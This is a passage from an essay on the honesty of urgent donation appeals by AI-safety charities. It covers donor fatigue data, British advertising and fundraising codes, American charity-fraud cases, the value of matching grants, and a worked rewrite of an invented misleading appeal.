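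A small charity would struggle to run such an experiment alone. If its subscribers responded at the same rate as the Danish e-mail readers, 4 in 1,000, it would need about 50,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 30 per cent increase from a dated warning. With 5,000 in each, it would expect about 20 gifts from one group and 26 from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several organisations would have to pool their lists, or one charity would have to repeat the test over many mailings.

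### Distress, fatigue and people who stop giving

In the Danish study, about 2 per cent of people who got an e-mail unsubscribed, five times as many as donated. The reminder raised the share who unsubscribed by 1.6 percentage points. That meant about 140 extra unsubscribers for 16 extra donors, or nearly nine for each donor. In the text messages, the short deadlines didn't significantly increase giving but roughly doubled the share who unsubscribed, from about 1.5 to 3 per cent.

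Whether that trade loses money depends on how long the charity expects to need its list. The e-mails raised about 18 cents per person reached, so losing 140 average subscribers costs about $25 per appeal. The 16 extra donors gave about $45 each, or $720 in total. The losses would exceed that gain after 29 further appeals, which would take seven to ten years at the charity's rate of three or four a year.

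A political campaign can ignore that sum because it ends on election day. A fundraiser who sincerely thinks there are three years left is in much the same position, so she has a financial reason to wear her supporters out. If she is wrong, she will have exhausted their patience and will still need them in 2035. The arithmetic also leaves out anything subscribers do besides giving, such as writing to a politician, which matters a great deal to groups that campaign for a halt.

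Some people do more than leave a list to avoid being asked for money. Damgaard and Gravert cite experiments in which shoppers left a supermarket by a less convenient door to get away from a collector, and householders hung up a sign asking fundraisers not to call. They also cite a finding that people often stop giving to an organisation because it asks too often. However, in a field experiment with five large Dutch charities, published in 2009, Merel van Diepen and colleagues found that extra mailings irritated people but the irritation didn't reduce what they gave.

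There is even less evidence on distress. Health researchers usually measure whether a frightening message persuades people, not whether it causes lasting distress. A finding that fear appeals rarely backfire is therefore about persuasion and is little evidence about wellbeing. Valentine's account of burnout concerns people who had built their lives around AI risk, and a donor who reads three emails a year may be little affected by them.

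MIRI could supply some of the missing evidence from its own records. Its recap includes the number of donors who came back in December 2025 (155) but not the number of earlier donors who didn't. Readers would have a better idea of who keeps giving if MIRI published how many of the 263 people who gave in the summer of 2015 have given since, and how many of the 195 new donors give again after two large gifts have removed the urgency.

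## What fundraising rules and law require of an urgent appeal

Advertising and fundraising bodies have long had to distinguish informing people from pressuring them. They wrote their rules with insurers, veterans' charities and animal campaigners in mind rather than AI, and neither side of the AI debate wrote them.

### Fear under the British advertising code

The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), an industry body, writes Britain's code for advertisements outside television and radio, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints. Under rule 4.2, in CAP's *Harm and Offence*, advertisers, including charities, need a justifiable reason for causing fear or distress. Even then, they mustn't cause too much of it, and they mustn't use a shocking claim or image just to get attention.

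The ASA's past rulings, which CAP's *Fear and distress* collects as non-binding advice, give some idea of how much fear an ad may provoke. In 2022 an ad for fire safety products asked people whether they had ever crawled out of a burning house or lost a loved one in a fire. The ASA thought some viewers would find it distressing but accepted it, given what the company was selling. The same year it ruled against a health insurer that called the National Health Service "at breaking point" and focused on worst cases without explaining them. In 2023 it ruled against ads for a food supplement that supposedly prevented memory loss. The ads mentioned time running out and limited stock, and the ASA thought this pressure to act quickly added to readers' fear of Alzheimer's disease.

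The supplement ads most closely resemble an appeal that combines a terrible danger with limited time to act. But the ASA also found that the ads' factual claims broke the code, so the ruling doesn't settle how the ASA would treat urgency about a well-supported danger. The insurance ruling matters more to a charity that calls extinction the default outcome without explanation. MIRI's 2025 appeal does better on this point because it explains what would cause extinction and refers readers to a book that argues for that claim.

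Unlike a fire alarm, a donation does little to protect the person who pays for it, but the ASA has also accepted distressing ads meant to help other people. It rejected complaints about a 2022 ad on suicide because the message might help save lives. It was less tolerant of a vegan charity's ad in which a smiling woman ate blood and offal, even though it agreed that people would understand the point about animals.

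The ASA doesn't seem to have ruled on any advertisement or donation appeal about the dangers of AI. Its AI cases concern products. Harper (2026), in *ASA Upholds Complaints About Ad For AI Tool*, described a ruling on a video app whose ad implied that users could remove a woman's clothes. LBC reported in *Ads for AI apps banned for sexually explicit content and objectifying women* that five more app makers lost cases in September over sexualised ads.

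MIRI's film about extinction could become the first test if it reaches British cinemas. The LessWrong user rcc complained that it doesn't explain how superintelligence would lead to extinction. That would be a real weakness under rule 4.2, since it's hard to justify frightening people about something without telling them why it might happen. Another LessWrong user thought the film was fine, partly because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea.

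### What the fundraising codes ask

The current edition of the Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. The code isn't law, but the regulator considers complaints about any charitable fundraising in the UK, including by groups not registered with it. It usually publishes its findings when a fundraiser breaks the code, and it can ask registered charities to take its badge off their materials. The code would clearly apply to a British group such as ControlAI when it asks for money. It is less clear when an American charity's web post that some British people happen to read counts as fundraising in the UK.

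Fundraisers break the code if they mislead donors by leaving things out, being inaccurate or unclear, or exaggerating. They also need appropriate evidence before making any claim, stated or implied, that people are likely to take literally. This second rule is the hardest for a timeline claim to meet. "AGI will arrive by 2028" is a literal claim that nobody has the evidence for, but a fundraiser can support "several forecasters we trust think AGI is more likely than not by 2028" by pointing to the forecasts. A countdown clock on a donation page also needs evidence, because it implies that something will happen when it reaches zero.

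Clifford's shipowner would fail this test, because under the code a fundraiser's sincerity doesn't make up for missing evidence.

The regulator also forbids undue pressure but doesn't define it. The code lists it alongside unreasonable persistence, intruding on someone's privacy and refusing to end a conversation when asked. These all concern how a fundraiser treats a person rather than how bad the news is, so one alarming email that a reader can delete is probably not undue pressure. Six reminders in a week might be, and charities have to be able to justify how often they write.

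The rules are stricter for people who collect money in the street or at the door. They must not act in a way that could reasonably upset potential donors or make them anxious, or try to make them feel guilty. The regulator presumably means the collector's manner, because a literal reading would stop a volunteer from explaining on a doorstep that AI might kill everyone, and would also stop a cancer charity's volunteer from saying much about cancer. A volunteer who asked a stranger how she would explain her refusal to her children would break the rule on either reading.

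Britain's fundraising code bars charities from encouraging donors to cancel or change an existing donation in order to give to them instead. A sincere AI fundraiser could easily break this rule without realizing it. Effective altruists often argue among themselves that superintelligence will arrive before a malaria charity's work pays off, but an appeal that used this argument to ask readers to move their monthly gift would break the code.

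In the United States, the Association of Fundraising Professionals (AFP) has its own code, which binds only its members, and it can expel them. Most people who write AI safety appeals probably don't belong. The examples in AFP's *Code of Ethical Standards* (2024) are still a good test, because several resemble lines that turn up in urgent appeals:

- "Your contribution will save a life" promises too much, and the honest version is that the donor can help save one.
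- A charity shouldn't threaten to close its doors if partial success would let it continue with fewer staff.
- It shouldn't claim that an overwhelming majority of local associations support it when people at their meetings only nodded.
- It shouldn't use a picture of a child with the claim that she has a 90 per cent chance of becoming an addict and dying young.

The last example shows that adding a number does not by itself make an appeal honest. If nobody can say where the 90 per cent came from, the figure only makes the fear look scientific. An appeal that gives an 87 per cent chance of extinction, with no account of who estimated it or how, has the same fault.

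AFP also expects its members not to harm supporters' economic well-being. This standard is vague, but it supports telling donors in an appeal not to stop saving for retirement because of a forecast.

### What counts as fraud in American law

American fraud law prohibits much less than these codes do. The main case on charity appeals is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003). VietNow, a veterans' charity, had a contract that let its professional fundraisers keep 85 per cent of what Illinois donors gave. The state's attorney general accused the fundraisers of misleading donors about how much would reach veterans.

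In the 1980s the Court had struck down laws that limited how much fundraisers could keep, because those laws applied whether or not a fundraiser had lied. The telemarketers argued that the Illinois case was another attempt to impose such a limit. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected that argument and held that a state may sue over specific fraudulent statements, since that helps donors make informed choices. The Court let the case go ahead without deciding whether these fundraisers had committed fraud.

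Such cases are deliberately hard to win. Illinois had to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that the telemarketers knew a statement was false, meant to mislead donors with it, and succeeded. Not disclosing fundraising costs isn't enough to win, according to the passage quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Prosecuting Fraudulent Appeals*. Scores of charities and commercial fundraisers backed the telemarketers, while 40 state regulators backed Illinois.

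The funding-gap claim is the most dangerous one for an AI charity to get wrong, because its staff know what a gift will pay for, how much the charity has in the bank and whether a match is still open. If they write "your gift will be doubled" when they know the matching money has run out, their conduct is close to what Illinois alleged. A charity that doesn't mention its two years of reserves is probably not committing fraud, but it may be breaking the British code, under which leaving out information can be misleading.

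Timeline claims are different because nobody knows the answer. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with claims that courts could not test for another reason. The defendants led the I Am movement, whose founder, Guy Ballard, had claimed to be a divine messenger who could cure incurable diseases. Prosecutors charged them with mail fraud over 18 statements, most of them religious, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

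The trial judge told the jurors to consider whether the defendants believed their claims, not whether the claims were true, and the jury convicted them. An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought the jury should also have considered whether the claims were true. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice William Douglas wrote that the First Amendment prevents a jury from deciding whether religious doctrines are true.

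Two of the dissents are relevant to AI appeals. Justice Robert Jackson doubted that a jury can separate what someone believes from what is believable, and he would have dismissed the case. Chief Justice Harlan Stone, however, thought prosecutors could challenge factual claims. If a preacher claimed to have cured hundreds of people, he thought they could show that there had been no cures.

A forecast about AI isn't a religious claim, even though critics sometimes call the people who make it a cult. It concerns machines that exist or might exist. Measurements of what AI can do make it more or less likely, and once the date comes, people can see what happened. The First Amendment's special protection for religious doctrine therefore gives a court no reason to keep this evidence from a jury. If a court did treat the forecast as religious doctrine, the fundraisers would be harder to sue.

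In practice a court would still face a question close to the one in *Ballard*, whether the fundraiser believed the claim. Nobody can prove in December 2026 that superintelligence won't arrive in 2028, so a prosecutor would have to show that the fundraiser didn't believe it would. Staff emails putting the chance at 5 per cent would be strong evidence against an appeal that called it certain. Soares's reported refusal to pay into a retirement account would be good evidence for the defence. A charity that signs a ten-year lease while telling donors that two years are left would have to explain why, though a person who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe can sensibly do both.

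The jury in *Ballard* couldn't ask whether the religious doctrines were well founded, but a jury could hear how a fundraiser arrived at her date for AGI. If she plainly made it up, that would suggest she never believed it. The Supreme Court went further in *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about company share offerings, and held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. That ruling interprets a securities statute and doesn't govern donation appeals, but the same problem arises when a fundraiser writes "we believe AGI is two years away" and doesn't mention that the belief comes from one podcast.

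### Matches and deadlines

Many appeals take their exact deadline from a matching grant. A match is counterfactual if, without the donors' gifts, the funder would keep the money or send it elsewhere. If the charity would get the whole sum regardless, "your gift will be doubled" is misleading.

During MIRI's drive in December 2025, donors discussed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's match online. One pointed out that the total stood at $547,024, half of it matching money. He projected that donors would give only about $368,000 by the end of the month, so MIRI would lose more than $1.2 million of the match. A part-time worker for the fund said that the match was meant to be counterfactual. He thought it mostly was, because any money MIRI failed to unlock would go back to Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who provides most of the fund's money.

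He added that it was harder to know what the fund would have given if MIRI had never asked for a match, but he guessed "less, but not a lot less". The fund wanted to reward charities that ask for matches, partly because other donors' gifts help it judge which charities are good. He also thought a poor response would make the fund somewhat less keen on MIRI in future.

The match may have added little to what MIRI would have received without it, but once the fund had attached the condition, the money depended on donors.

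It may not have depended on any one of them. Let p be the chance that a donor's extra dollar brings in a matching dollar, and v the value of what the funder would otherwise do with that dollar, compared with giving it to the charity. Her dollar is then worth:

1 + p × (1 − v)

| p | v | What a $1 gift is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | $2.00 |
| 100% | 0.8 | $1.20 |
| 30% | 0.5 | $1.15 |
| 0% | any | $1.00 |

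The word "doubled" is justified only in the first row. The funder has to have no good alternative use for the money, and the donor has to be sure that other people won't fill the match without her.

About $200,000 of the gifts to MIRI ended up unmatched, so no single gift smaller than that affected the match, unless it persuaded other people to give. Donors in early December couldn't have known this, and on the pessimistic projection above, p was close to 100 per cent. Another participant suspected that MIRI had larger funders ready to step in if the drive failed. He called this pure speculation, but a large anonymous donor appeared in January.

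None of this made MIRI's wording false, because it stated the cap, the date and the condition. Donors would also have benefited from knowing where unclaimed money would go and whether MIRI expected to reach the cap.

A deadline is honest if something actually changes on that day. MIRI's deadline was honest because MIRI could have lost matching money if donors had waited until January. If a funder quietly extends the match whenever a drive falls short, the date only serves to hurry people, and a charity that knows this misleads them by printing it. "This winter" sounds like a deadline, but readers can't tell what they would lose by waiting until March.

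### Rewriting an appeal

Here is a short appeal from an invented charity:

> Superintelligence will arrive by 2028 and kill everyone you love. Experts agree that we are almost out of time. We urgently need $300,000 this winter or our work will end. Every dollar you give will be doubled. Please give now, before it's too late.

The charity sends staff to explain AI risk to state legislators. It spends $75,000 a month and has $450,000 in reserve. Most of its staff put the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 at about 20 per cent, and their median forecast is 2033. A foundation has promised to match gifts made by 31 January 2027, up to $100,000.

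"Superintelligence will arrive by 2028" is the worst sentence. It presents a 20 per cent chance as a certainty, so it exaggerates under the British code and lacks appropriate evidence. The staff also know that it misstates their beliefs, so it comes closest to the kind of falsehood a prosecutor would look for in a case like *Ballard*. "Kill everyone you love" adds fear but no information. A charity might be able to justify telling people that everyone could die, but rule 4.2 also limits how much fear it may cause, and the sentence gives no explanation that would help to justify that fear.

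"Experts agree" is AFP's nodding audience again. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a median date of 2050 for AGI, never mind superintelligence.

The claim "or our work will end" is false, because the reserves would last six months without any donations. It is nearly identical to AFP's example about closing the doors.

"Every dollar you give will be doubled" is true only until the match reaches $100,000 or January ends. The last sentence is a call to hurry with no reason given beyond the fear, much like the supplement ads.

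A version that would meet the standards might look like this:

> Most of our staff think there is about a 1 in 5 chance that AI far more capable than any human will exist by the end of 2028. Our median forecast is 2033, and many experts expect it much later. If companies build it with today's methods, we think it could kill everyone. Our website gives our reasons and the main objections to them. We brief state legislators about this risk. Most legislatures open in January and finish their main business by early summer. We have found three people who could start in February, at $100,000 each for the year. Gifts that reach us by 31 January will let us hire them in time for this year's bills. Later gifts will help with next year's. We have $450,000 in reserve, enough to fund our present team for six months. We hope to raise $200,000 from donors. If we raise less, we will hire fewer people. If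 we raise more, we will add the extra to our reserves and stop asking until the summer. A foundation will match every dollar donors give by 31 January, up to $100,000 in total. If donors give less than that, the foundation will keep the rest and expects to give it to other AI safety groups. We think we will reach the limit, so your gift may not bring in any extra money.

The reason to give now is the legislative calendar, and it would still hold if superintelligence were 25 years away, as long as early laws matter. The forecast is instead the reason to want these laws at all. A donor who thinks 1 in 5 is far too high can still see what her money would do and decide whether that is worth funding.

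The rewritten appeal still says that AI could kill everyone, which will distress some readers. But it also gives the odds, the reasons and something readers can do, so it is much easier to justify under rule 4.2 than the original. Few charities would choose to print its last sentence, and the codes probably don't require it as long as the charity states the cap and doesn't promise to double every gift.

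The new version is several times as long as the old one, and many people won't finish it. A fundraiser with room for only two sentences could write, "We think there is about a 1 in 5 chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028. Gifts by 31 January will help us brief legislators before they vote this spring." That leaves out the reserves and the match, but it doesn't mislead anyone about them because it doesn't claim that the charity is about to close or that anyone will double the gift.
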